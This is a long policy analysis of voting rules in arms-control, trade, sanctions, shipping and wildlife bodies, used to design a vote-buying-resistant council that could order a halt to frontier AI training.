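In May 1996 the chairman of the talks, Ambassador Ramaker, proposed requiring a simple majority of the Council, or 26 members, to approve an inspection. The United States said it could accept this. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, replied that launching an inspection was a matter of substance, which needed a two-thirds majority, or 34. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three-fifths, or 31. The United States held out for 26 until August, when Sha made clear that China could not sign without a change, and the two governments settled on 30. According to the Acronym Institute, this was the only substantive change to a text that Ramaker had declared final in June, and he tried to present it as procedural.

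The concession lowered the number of withheld votes needed to block an inspection from 26 to 22, while China's original demand would have lowered it to 18. Before it turned to the voting rule, China had also given way on evidence by accepting that inspection requests could rely on national intelligence. *Article IV*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the US government's analysis of the treaty, describes the 30-vote rule as part of the compromise that allowed negotiators to conclude the treaty.

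Once a test-ban inspection has begun, the default reverses. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days and continue unless a majority of all Council members, 26 of 51, votes within 72 hours to stop them. In the earlier example, with 35 supporters and 16 opponents, the accused state would have to buy ten votes to end the inspection, compared with six to prevent it, and abstentions would no longer help it. More intrusive steps, such as drilling for radioactive samples or extending the inspection by up to 70 days beyond the usual 60, need 26 votes in favour. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless two-thirds of the Council disagrees.

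### Should a halt finding be easier to affirm than to overturn?

The usual argument for a lopsided rule is that the two mistakes do unequal harm. Let p be the probability that a halt finding is true, M the harm of a missed halt and F the harm of a false halt. The expected harm is (1 − p)F if the council keeps the finding and pM if it cancels it. A council that wants to minimise expected harm should therefore keep the finding whenever p is greater than F/(F + M). If a missed halt would do nine times as much harm as a false one, the council should keep any finding with more than a one-in-ten chance of being true.

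This calculation justifies a low standard of proof, but honest members could apply that standard under simple majority rule. The case for unequal thresholds depends on some members not judging honestly. If most bribes are aimed at cancelling true findings, a rule that makes cancelling difficult offsets them. Asada adds that the default changes the debate, because under the chemical weapons rule members would have to discuss whether a request was frivolous, and opponents would have to argue persuasively that it was. A member that sold its vote would have to defend that argument in front of the others.

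The affirming and overturning thresholds have to be set together. Suppose a council of n members needs a votes to affirm a finding and o votes to overturn it, both counted against the whole membership. A buyer can prevent the finding by getting n − a + 1 members to withhold their votes, or cancel it later with o votes, and will choose whichever is cheaper. On the test-ban Council those numbers are 22 and 26, so raising the overturning threshold to 40 would not protect an inspection that a buyer could block at the start. The chemical weapons convention requires no affirming vote, so a buyer can stop an inspection only by securing 31 votes against it.

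The main objection to a high overturning threshold is that it makes false findings cheap to protect. If overturning a finding takes o votes on a council of n members, a buyer can protect it by getting n − o + 1 members not to vote against it, and that number falls as o rises. Under the chemical weapons rule, a state making an abusive request needs 11 members to withhold their votes, or nine if both it and the accused state sit on the Council. Those members only have to abstain, so cheap abstentions help the accuser. If a halt treaty copied the rule, a state whose AI companies were behind could pause the leader's training by getting about a quarter of the council to abstain, even if everyone else thought the finding was wrong.

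The chemical weapons convention lets its Council refuse inspection requests that are frivolous, abusive or out of scope, so a single state cannot send inspectors anywhere it likes. The accused state has a remedy, and members can judge a request without knowing whether the accusation is true. The Council may not refuse a request just because it doubts the evidence or finds the timing awkward, which reassures the accuser.

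The filter stops only flagrant abuse. The Council would have no ground for stopping a request that is sincere and well documented but mistaken. It has only 12 hours to decide, and even a flagrantly abusive request goes ahead if 11 members do not vote against it, so a state with 11 loyal allies on the Council could get any request through.

Article IX of the chemical weapons treaty requires the Council to consider, after an inspection, whether the requesting state abused its right to request inspections and should bear any of the cost. The test-ban treaty is stricter, since the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation responsible for it, also allows its Council to suspend a state's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. But that Council normally needs two-thirds of all its members to decide matters of substance, so 18 sympathetic members could probably protect an abuser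 by withholding their votes. Neither treaty compensates the accused state for the disruption.

This may be good enough for an inspection. A false accusation disrupts the accused state for some days and puts its secrets at some risk, and the inspectors then report that they found nothing. F in the calculation above is therefore small. But a company could lose months of work and billions of dollars to a false halt, and the finding would stay in force until somebody showed it was wrong. A rule that filters out frivolous findings would not help a company whose model produced ambiguous test results.

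The Iranian and Australian drafts suggest that a treaty could reduce F by making a short pause easy to start and hard to stop, while requiring a fresh affirmative vote for a longer halt. A false finding would then halt work for weeks rather than years. However, a buyer could ignore the first decision and wait for the second, when withheld votes would again be enough to prevent a longer halt. The short pause would therefore need to produce evidence clear enough to make a paid abstention embarrassing.

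### No requests and no votes

No state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical weapons convention's first eight years. Mathews, writing about the convention's first review conference in 2003, recalls that some people had expected at least three or four requests a year. The inspectors had practised for them, and one exercise simulated the whole process, including a special session of the Council. At the 2003 conference the United States said it believed Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents, and it also named Sudan as a concern. However, it preferred to raise such matters in private talks, which it said had often been successful.

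Asada offers several explanations, none of them about the difficulty of winning the vote. An inspection might find nothing even if the accused state was guilty, particularly if nobody knew the right site. The public would take that as proof of innocence, which would make it harder for the accuser to justify acting alone. A request might also reveal the accuser's intelligence sources or damage its relations with the accused state.

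States also fear retaliation, and this fear is worse when an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. If the United States asked for an inspection in Iran, Iran could ask for one in the United States, and Washington would need 31 votes to stop it. Two states that host frontier AI companies might each hesitate to support a finding against the other for the same reason.

Governments also disagreed about how normal these inspections should be. Britain wanted them used regularly, arguing that states would not fear a procedure that nobody used. India compared an inspection to entering somebody else's house and said it should not become routine. The Non-Aligned Movement and China called inspections a last resort, although the convention does not require states to try consultation first.

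No state has made a request, so the 31-vote rule has not been tested by bribery, and the filter has not had to stop an abusive request. The feared harassing requests did not come, but neither did the justified requests that the rule was supposed to protect. Making votes expensive may also have moved the pressure to an earlier stage. Any state may make a request, but few have the intelligence to support one, and threatening those few could be cheaper than buying 31 votes. A buyer could do the same under a halt treaty that depended on a member state to start the process. Letting technical staff start it would close off that route.

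The Council has never voted on an inspection under the test-ban rule, because the treaty has not entered into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified. *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) still lists inspections among the elements that the verification system "was to consist of".

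The two treaties' records don't show that a red light attracts members or that a green light repels them. Nearly every state has joined the chemical weapons convention, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, all of which argued against a red light in the test-ban talks. They may have been willing to accept easy inspection of chemical plants but not of nuclear sites. If so, a state's position depends on how much it thinks it has to lose, and frontier AI is probably closer to nuclear weapons in that respect. The test-ban treaty has also failed to enter into force for other reasons. India, for example, wanted a commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons by a set date, and did not sign when it failed to get one.

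China's position in 1996 is more direct evidence. China said it would not sign unless inspections became harder to approve, and it signed after the threshold rose by four votes. This was a real but modest concession to gain its participation, and it did not secure ratification. The United States had wanted an easier rule but accepted a harder one to keep China in, so both powers were willing to compromise.

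Joining under an easy default does not guarantee that a state will comply either. The 1998 US law implementing the chemical weapons convention lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention gives states no such right, and Asada concludes that refusing an inspection under the law would be a breach. A host state that could not outvote a halt finding might pass a similar law before joining, and would then have no need to buy votes.

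## Decisions that stand unless enough states object

No state has tested the chemical weapons convention's rule that inspections go ahead unless enough states object. However, powerful states have fought decisions that take effect by default in three other bodies: the World Trade Organization (WTO), the UN Security Council and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. They blocked appointments, withheld reports or postponed meetings, but did not overturn any decision under the rule that protected it. Most of this required no bribes because the opponents used their own votes.

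### Trade rulings that only unanimity can reject

When one government complains that another has broken the WTO's trade rules, a panel hears the case and writes a report. The report becomes binding once the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, adopts it. Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, adoption required consensus, meaning that no member present formally objected, so the losing government could block the ruling against itself.

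In 1995, the WTO's founding rules reversed the default for dispute reports. Under negative consensus, members adopt a report unless every member present agrees to reject it. The winner would have to agree too, so the loser could not block the report even by bribing every government except the winner's.

The same rule applies to creating panels. On 24 November 2026, Brazil asked for a panel on US duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, and the United States refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A government can refuse only the first request. If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, the panel goes ahead unless every member, including Brazil, agrees to drop it.

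Negative consensus protects wrong rulings as firmly as correct ones. One member can keep a mistaken report in force, whereas it takes 11 to protect a mistaken chemical weapons inspection. To address this, the negotiators created a standing Appellate Body of seven people, three of whom would hear each appeal against a panel's legal reasoning. Its reports also took effect by negative consensus, but its members were chosen by ordinary consensus, so any one government could block an appointment.

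From 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment to the WTO's Appellate Body. Members serve fixed terms, and by 11 December 2019 too few remained to hear a new appeal. The EU says that guaranteed access to binding settlement with a right of appeal ended that day (EEAS, *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting*, 2026). Kanth (2026) reported in *Eight years on, US continues to paralyse dispute settlement system* that all seven seats were vacant by January 2026.

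The vacancies also disabled the protected rule. WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a loser that appeals to a body with no members can block the report's adoption indefinitely. In a dispute between India and Taiwan, the US Trade Representative's office said in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that members would consider the report under negative consensus "unless either party were to appeal the panel report first". The loser has therefore regained roughly the veto that it lost in 1995. If a panel rules for Brazil, Washington can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

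At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. As Colombia reminded the meeting, WTO rules oblige members to fill vacancies as they arise, but the rules provide no substitute procedure if members don't.

The United States says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It told the November meeting that these breaches had become systemic and that no one had acted on them. In April the Trade Representative's office added that the limits on dispute settlement keep the country from being bound by rules that Congress has not approved. Most other members want the Appellate Body back. But a government that believes a protected body keeps making the same mistake, and cannot overturn its ruling in any single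 case, will look for something else it can block, and appointments were the obvious choice. A state that hosts frontier AI companies could make the same complaint about testers who read the capability trigger a little more broadly each year.

Some WTO members have partly worked around the blockage by joining an interim arrangement that sends their appeals to arbitration. It binds only the members that join, so it does not apply when the losing member has stayed out. In October 2026, members also discussed making panel reports final, which would remove the appeal stage that the United States disabled and the check it provides on mistaken panels.

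### Sanctions that returned without a vote in favour

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Under ordinary Security Council procedure, restoring the sanctions would have been almost impossible because Russia or China could have vetoed it. Resolution 2231 avoided this problem by having the Council vote on whether to continue the relief instead of whether to restore the sanctions. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously in July 2015, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

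Any government in the nuclear deal could notify the Council that Iran was failing significantly to keep its commitments. Unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief, the old sanctions came back. Diplomats called this "snapback".

Britain and France were parties to the nuclear deal and had vetoes on the Security Council, so either could accuse Iran and then veto continued sanctions relief on its own. Iran could not have prevented this even by buying the other fourteen votes. Like negative consensus, the rule made a missed finding nearly impossible to buy, but only the accuser's own restraint protected against a false one.

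In August 2025, France, Germany and Britain used this procedure to start restoring UN sanctions on Iran, two months before the resolution was due to expire. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. Iran's representative praised Guyana for its "courage in resisting pressure", although the Western vetoes would have blocked the resolution however Guyana voted. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the relief for six months, and the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records the same count. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

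Russia and China rejected this. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's representative said after the second vote. Russia argued that the Europeans had themselves violated the deal and had no right to use its enforcement clause, while China blamed the United States for abandoning it. Both also maintained that the whole framework expired on 18 October 2025 and that this ended the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. The UN Secretariat disagreed and put the sanctions list back on its website. Only the Council could have settled the dispute authoritatively, and both sides have vetoes there.

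China's representative also complained at a meeting in June 2026 that the Council "has never reached a consensus" on invoking snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The 2015 resolution, which China voted for, was designed to work without such a consensus. But the argument is easy to make to people who don't know the resolution, since no majority ever voted to restore the sanctions. An AI halt that took effect because too few states objected would be open to the same complaint.

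### What Russia and China could still block

The return of the sanctions also revived a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Both depended on decisions that the 2015 resolution did not protect.

The Secretary-General proposed members for the panel, but the Council never approved them. Appointments need consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*), so the panel formally existed for a year without any experts.

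The committee had no chair. The Council allocates its committee chairs as a package. Russia and China would not accept a package that included the Iran committee, and the Western members would not accept one that left it out. The *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes this standoff. The dispute also held up the other committees. By 19 August the Council had still not agreed who would lead its committees for the year, Massoud (2026) reports in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*.

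The committee's reports could also be blocked, because its members approve them by consensus. When the United States held the Council's presidency in March 2026, it took over the chair's functions and drafted the overdue report itself, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Russia and China objected. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia has since told the Council that the two countries also blocked its programme of work for that month.

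The panel's mandate lasted only a year, and renewing it took an ordinary resolution, which Russia and China could veto. They did so on 17 September 2026, although eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Jennifer Locetta, the US deputy ambassador, said the vetoes were part of a wider effort against expert monitoring. Her examples in the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) include delayed or refused appointments for Yemen and the Central African Republic. A Russian veto had already ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in March 2024.

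The sanctions remain in force, according to the Associated Press, and still freeze Iranian assets and forbid arms sales. But the opponents removed the Council's own means of finding out who violates them. The opponents also treat the sanctions as void, so a Chinese or Russian company that ignores them has little to fear from its own government.

In June 2026 Russia asked for a vote on whether the Security Council should hold its meeting about Iran. Vetoes do not apply to procedural questions, and the meeting went ahead by eleven votes to two. At that meeting Liberia proposed that the Secretariat should report on the sanctions in the meantime. By October Washington wanted a new multilateral body to do the monitoring, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). The Associated Press mentions an arrangement like the one that followed the end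 of the North Korea panel, in which a group of willing states would monitor the sanctions. Such a group can gather evidence, but states that reject the sanctions are unlikely to trust it.

The voting rule did not cause all of this. The United States had left the nuclear deal, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and by September 2026 a further war with Iran had lasted more than six months. Russia and China might have obstructed the sanctions even if a large majority of the Council had voted to restore them. Their conduct is still relevant to AI, because a halt body would probably need the United States and China to cooperate after one of them had lost a vote.

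### A shipping rule that never reached its default

To amend MARPOL, the IMO's main treaty on pollution from ships, a committee of member states first approves a draft. The treaty's parties then adopt it at a later session, which takes two-thirds of those present and voting. Under a procedure called tacit acceptance, an adopted amendment takes effect ten months later, according to the magazine Renewable Matter, unless one-third of the parties object or countries with half the world's shipping tonnage do.

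Under the alternative, explicit acceptance, an amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the governments have written to the IMO to accept it. The IMO says on its website that most amendments adopted this way have never entered into force.

An opponent needs about the same number of states to block an amendment under either method. The annex on air pollution has 108 parties. Under tacit acceptance, 36 of them can stop an amendment by objecting. Under explicit acceptance, 37 can stop it by never sending a written acceptance. But a state that objects must publicly oppose something that most other states have just adopted, whereas a government may fail to send its acceptance because its parliament is busy or the file is lost. A buyer would therefore not have to pay for many of the missing acceptances.

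The weak point of tacit acceptance is counting objections by shipping tonnage, because a few countries register much of the world's fleet. A buyer could approach only the countries with the largest registries.

In April 2025 the committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuel, tighten the limits each year and charge ships that exceeded them. The vote was 63 to 16, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). The committee was due to adopt the framework at an extraordinary session in London in October 2025.

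The United States threatened governments that supported the framework. The environmental news site Mongabay reports that the threats included tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and that American delegates repeated them on the floor of the meeting. In a joint statement on 10 October, three cabinet secretaries said they were considering sanctions and a ban on some ships entering US ports. Renewable Matter adds that the statement also covered sanctions on individual officials. A threat of tariffs over a vote on ship fuel is unrelated to the rule's merits, so it counts as vote buying in the sense used here. Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire who wants stricter climate rules, wrote to the delegates offering support to any country or individual under threat, which is an unusual case of a private buyer on the other side.

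The session ended on 17 October without a vote on the framework. S&P Global and Mongabay report that Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, though Renewable Matter attributes the proposal to Singapore. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent. Because the motion was procedural, it needed only a simple majority, and 27 delegations that were not parties to the annex could vote on it.

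Adjournment needed 54 votes, more than it would have taken to defeat adoption. If the 79 states that voted in April had voted again on adoption, 27 of them could have defeated it, because the other 52 would have fallen just short of two-thirds. Even with all 108 parties voting, 37 would have been enough. But adjournment was easier for each government to support. China, India and Panama had backed the framework in April and voted for the delay in October, while Japan, Greece and Cyprus moved from support to abstention. All six could say that they still wanted a climate rule for shipping and only needed more time. In the same way, a council member whose vote had been bought would find it easier to postpone a halt finding than to deny it.

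The motion would have failed if four of its supporters had voted the other way, since the result would then have been 53 to 53.

These accounts don't show how many votes the threats changed. Renewable Matter links the Greek and Cypriot abstentions to their shipowners' worries about fuel costs, which would have existed without any threat. A Saudi delegate argued that the organisation should not adopt the framework as "a divided house". Some Pacific island states, which had abstained in April because they thought the framework too weak, supported it in October despite the pressure. The decision was also largely about costs and interests, and a state that changes its mind about a carbon price is not giving a false answer to a factual question. Still, the threats were numerous and public enough that Brazil complained about them in the meeting, and with a margin of eight votes, they could have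 affected the outcome. A secret ballot is one possible defence against such threats.

### Changing the acceptance rule in the middle of a case

At the same October meeting, the United States tried to move the framework from tacit acceptance, which the drafters had designed it for, to explicit acceptance. Denmark, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Brazil and India were among those defending tacit acceptance, while China's position wavered during the week. The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, warned that explicit ratification could prolong uncertainty for years or decades. The meeting adjourned before deciding the question.

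If the change had succeeded, the framework could have won the adoption vote and still never taken effect. Each government would have needed to ratify it at home, and the threats could have continued throughout that process, with no meeting or deadline to limit how long they lasted. Felix Klann of the campaign group Transport & Environment, which supported the framework, called the proposal a delay tactic.

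The adjournment also changed the default for the following year. *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026), from the trade publication Ship & Bunker, explains that the extraordinary session would resume only if the regular committee confirmed that it wanted to reconvene the session. Opponents therefore only had to prevent the decision that supporters needed just to return to where they had been.

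In late November 2026 a working group failed to agree on a compromise text, although most of the states that spoke still supported the framework's design, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). On 30 November the IMO gave 4 December, the day it had reserved for the adoption vote, to the regular committee. That day ended with a second deferral, which the World Resources Institute blamed on differences with a handful of countries in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

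Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's Secretary-General, defended the decision not to hold a vote. He argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, because a shipping rule depends on the governments that register and inspect ships, just as an AI halt would depend on the governments that host data centres.

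The delay also changed the substance. The committee approved an outline that will replace the framework as the basis for talks in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline drops the framework's two levels of emissions targets for an initial period and leaves the new targets blank. Companies could also comply by investing in clean shipping projects that earn them a return, an idea from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and Tonga fears that the remaining disagreements will be impossible to resolve at the next meeting. The opponents, who lost a vote by 63 to 16 in April 2025, thus obtained a weaker draft without winning a vote on the original.

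A year's delay would do more harm in AI than in shipping, because a developer could finish the suspect model, and probably its successor, before the adjourned meeting resumed.

### Protecting the steps around a halt finding

Suppose the council of 40 used earlier adopts a strong default, under which a halt finding stands unless three-quarters of the members, or 30, vote to overturn it. As before, 30 members accept a true finding and ten would vote against it unpaid, so a buyer would need to win over 20 of those who accept it. The table shows what happens if the treaty leaves other decisions under the kinds of rules international bodies often use.

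| What the buyer wants | Voting rule | Members the buyer must win over |
|---|---|---|
| Overturn the finding | 30 votes | 20 |
| Change the overturning rule | 27 votes | 17 |
| Adjourn before the finding takes effect | 21 votes | 11 |
| Stop the testers' budget | The budget needs 27 votes in favour | 4 |
| Leave the testers' posts empty | Appointments need consensus | 0 |

The last figure is zero because one of the ten opponents can refuse the appointments on its own. To prevent a halt, a buyer only has to pay for the cheapest step that would block the finding or leave it without effect, so raising the overturning threshold from 30 to 35 would make no difference to this buyer.

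Appointments could follow the same default as the finding, with an official nominating testers who take up their posts unless 30 members object. Under this rule, the Secretary-General's nominees for the Iran panel would have started work in 2025. But it would shift influence to whoever makes the nominations, and a buyer might find it cheaper to buy one official than 20 governments. Letting testers stay until their successors arrive avoids that problem, but a group that likes the present testers could then keep them by blocking new ones.

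The simplest protection against adjournments is for a finding to take effect on the day the testers issue it, so that the halt stays in place if the meeting is postponed. Suspending the finding would need the full 30 votes. The treaty should also set the date on which an adjourned meeting resumes, without requiring another decision. A vote buyer would then gain little from delay, but someone protecting a false halt would gain from it, so the host state would need a right to a prompt vote.

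The treaty would have to settle in advance which questions are procedural. At the IMO, classifying a question as procedural brought in 27 more delegations and lowered the majority required. In the Security Council, it removed the veto and helped the majority hold its meeting on Iran. A drafter cannot predict whom a vague category will favour, so it is safer to state that no motion to delay or suspend a finding is procedural.

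Under the MIRI draft agreement, the budget needs the consent of both founders, so either government could leave the technical body unable to pay its inspectors without ever vetoing a pause. If last year's budget continued automatically whenever the council failed to agree on a new one, neither government could block the budget by withholding its consent. But a voting rule cannot make a state pay, and the richest contributors would probably be the states that host frontier developers. A reserve covering several years of work, which members paid into on joining, would give the body time to find other money.

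Changing the voting rules should take at least as many votes as overturning a finding, and changes should not apply to findings already made. Otherwise a buyer could first lower the threshold to 21 and then overturn the finding. The United States attempted something close to this with the acceptance rule in London.

Even a treaty with all these protections would face the argument that Russia and China made over Iran, that the default was never validly triggered. The treaty could name an official to certify that the testers had followed the procedure, and let the certificate stand unless 30 members rejected it. Other governments could then cite the certificate as a clear legal answer, but it would not bring a refusing power back to the committee.

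Leaving states no way to block a decision also has a drawback. If the WTO's 1995 rules had prevented a single member from blocking appointments, the United States could not have emptied the Appellate Body, but it might have ignored rulings or left the organisation instead. Before joining a halt treaty, Washington and Beijing would each want some recourse against testers they considered biased. The treaty could give states a right to demand a new test, with the halt ending automatically if independent testers find that the system is below the trigger. A host state could then end a mistaken halt with evidence, without having to collect 30 votes.

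A repeat test would not settle a complaint like the American one about how the Appellate Body read the rules across many cases. The voting rules could let the council redefine the trigger for future systems by a smaller majority, leaving existing findings alone. A state about to cross the trigger could use that power to raise it first, so a new definition should take effect only after a notice period longer than a frontier training run.

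## Secret ballots in whaling, wildlife and aviation bodies

The American threats over the shipping framework depended on knowing how each government voted. When votes are secret, a state does not know whom to punish for defying it, and a buyer cannot be sure it got the vote it paid for. A secret ballot would let a threatened member of a halt council vote on the evidence and then tell the threatening government that it had complied.

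In 1994, Zimbabwe's delegate told a committee of CITES, the treaty that regulates international trade in endangered species, that governments came under pressure to vote a certain way. The delegate said that even asking for a secret ballot was risky, because others would suspect that the government meant to vote differently. The American delegate replied that delegations answer to their governments, so in principle they should not need to vote in secret. Both arguments appear in *History of Secret Ballots and CITES* by SSN, a network of conservation groups that wants fewer secret votes.

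Secrecy hides votes from the public as well as from buyers, which makes governments less accountable. If a government sold its vote and helped to cancel a true halt finding, its parliament, citizens and allies could not find out. A minister could say the country had voted to uphold the finding, but a minister who had sold the vote would say the same. Any proof that let a parliament check the vote would also let a buyer check it. Secrecy also weakens a government's control over its own delegate, who could ignore instructions without anyone at home knowing.

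### The whaling commission's open votes on secrecy

The International Whaling Commission voted down Japan's proposals for secret ballots in 2004, 2005 and 2006. Japan wanted to end the commission's ban on commercial whaling, and critics accused it of using aid to persuade poor countries to join and vote with it. Lifting the ban required three-quarters of the votes, but a simple majority could change the voting method.

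| Meeting | For secret ballots | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 2004, Sorrento, Italy | 24 | 29 |
| 2005, Ulsan, South Korea | 27 | 30 |
| 2006, St Kitts and Nevis | 30 | 33 |

Critics of vote buying wanted to keep voting open. Greenpeace's *IWC first vote* argued that the 2004 result "lets the world know who the bought nations are", and listed how every member had voted. It also said that all four states that joined that year supported secrecy, although its own list names only three of them. In 2006 The Independent's *Japan buys votes to take control of whaling body* warned that a secret ballot would make bought votes impossible to trace, and that more countries would then join Japan's side.

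Japan said secret ballots would allow Caribbean and Pacific nations to back its position, according to Reuters' *Japan defeated on whaling at the International Whaling Commission* (2006). African and Caribbean members largely agreed with Japan in 2005, The Irish Times' *Pro-whaling nations suffer early vote defeat* reports. Norway's ambassador told Reuters he was very disappointed with the arguments against secret votes. On this view, the improper pressure, such as a published list of "bought nations", came from rich anti-whaling governments and campaigners.

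If Japan was buying votes, it is odd that it wanted secret ballots, which would have stopped it from checking them. One explanation is that Japan was right, and some governments did favour whaling but were afraid to say so. Another is that Japan trusted its allies. A buyer with a long relationship with a small state can judge its loyalty from the vote totals and from what its officials say, without seeing every ballot.

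Secrecy can also make votes cheaper to buy, because it removes voters' fear of other people's anger. In Dal Bó's model, that fear raises the price. The whaling votes cannot show which explanation is right, because the commission never tried a secret ballot.

The effect of a secret ballot on a halt council depends on whom its members fear most. Secrecy would make it easier for a government that depends on a host state for loans or military protection to affirm a true finding, but also easier for a government whose own citizens were frightened of AI to reject one.

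Governments' votes on secrecy did not always match their views on whaling. Denmark supported whaling but opposed secret ballots. At the 2005 meeting, China gave conservationists a one-vote victory on whale sanctuaries and then sided with Japan in favour of secret ballots, according to OrcaLab's *IWC 2005 meeting opens* (2005), an observer's account.

Attendance also affected the results. Gambia, Togo and Nauru had recently joined and seemed likely to vote with Japan, but they missed the 2005 vote because they had not arrived or had not paid their dues. With their votes, the result would have been 30 to 30. Before the 2006 meeting, The Independent expected Japan's side to have 37 members against 30, but the NZ Herald reported that the proposal for secret ballots lost 30 to 33, with one abstention. Later in the same meeting, Japan won its first majority in more than twenty years, on a declaration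 criticising the whaling ban.

The campaign group Sea Shepherd alleged in *The Whaling Games End in St. Kitts* (2006) that Togo arrived two days late that year and paid $13,000 in dues in Japanese yen from a brown paper bag. Togo and Japan said Togo had made its own decisions. Even if the story is wrong, a buyer could still pay for a country's attendance under a secret ballot, since everyone can see who is in the room.

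### Eleven states can make a CITES vote secret

CITES has used three rules. At its first five conferences, any delegation could demand a secret ballot. Few did until 1985, when the conference held six and governments decided these took too long. From 1987 to 1992, a majority had to approve each secret ballot by show of hands, and none took place at the three conferences held in that period.

In 1994 the conference adopted a British compromise, under which a secret ballot goes ahead if one delegation requests it and ten others second it. Secret votes rose from one that year to 16 in 1997 and 17 in 2002, and averaged about ten a conference up to 2010. SSN concludes that governments would seldom ask for secrecy if they had to win an open majority for it, but it notes that the two requirements always applied together, so nobody can tell which one deterred requests.

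The present rule has an advantage for weak states. The request for a secret ballot is public because the chair reads out the seconders' names, but a vulnerable government can leave it to eleven bolder ones and still vote in secret. A halt treaty could go further and make secrecy automatic, as Colombia suggested for CITES in 1994.

Under CITES rules, secret ballots "shall not normally be used" except in elections. Chile and Mexico argued in *Proposed amendment to Rule 25 on methods of voting* (2013) that this was no longer true. Of 69 secret votes since the rule changed, they wrote, 48 concerned marine life and 17 concerned elephants or ivory. Those subjects have the most money at stake and the loudest campaigns, so secret ballots were used where the pressure was probably greatest, but also where citizens most wanted to see the votes.

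At the 2013 conference in Bangkok, several governments tried to make secret ballots harder to call. The European Union, Mexico and the United States said that voting should be open. China and Japan said that the existing rule struck a fair balance between transparency and democracy, according to CITES's *Summary record of the second plenary session* (2013). The chair ruled that a simple majority could change the rules, and Japan appealed against the ruling. At China's request, the conference then held every vote on the matter in secret, with these results from CITES's *Summary record of the fourth plenary session* (2013):

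| Question | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require two-thirds to change the rules (Japan's appeal) | 71 | 56 | 3 |
| Require 40 supporters for a secret ballot | 67 | 60 | 4 |
| Require a simple majority | 62 | 62 | 5 |
| Require 25 supporters | 41 | 91 | 1 |
| Require one-third of representatives | 66 | 64 | 2 |
| Forbid secret votes on whether to vote in secret | 67 | 50 | 11 |

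Japan's appeal, which needed only a simple majority, decided the outcome. Three of the five proposals that followed got more votes for than against, but none reached two-thirds. The last needed 78 of the 117 votes cast and got 67. A government could have praised transparency in its speech and then voted against it without anyone knowing. When a CITES working group returned to the question after the 2016 conference, its members were still about evenly divided.

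In 2025 the conference in Samarkand used secret ballots on some of its most disputed questions. It rejected new protections for eels, with nearly 75 per cent of votes against (The Jakarta Post, *Wildlife trade body rejects new eel protections*, 2025). It also rejected southern African proposals to reopen some trade in rhino horn and ivory. The rhino horn proposal got 31 votes to 70, with 18 abstentions (Steynberg and Smit, *CITES votes no to Namibia’s ivory, rhino horn trade proposal*). It needed 68 of the 101 votes cast, so a buyer would have needed dozens of extra votes. These results are therefore weak evidence of how secrecy works in a close contest.

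There is also no good evidence on whether secret ballots have kept vote buyers away from CITES. Its Secretary-General, Ivonne Higuero, said that rumours of vote buying had circulated for years, but "I have never seen any proof", according to NewsDay's *Allegations of vote rigging at CITES refuse to die*. Higuero asked governments with evidence to take it to the treaty's Standing Committee. Secrecy makes such evidence harder to collect, because nobody can compare a country's vote with the aid it received.

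### Reasons without names in the aviation council

The wildlife conference mostly decides policy. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, also judges legal disputes between states, which makes it more like a halt council. It has 36 members, and a member that is party to a dispute may not vote on it.

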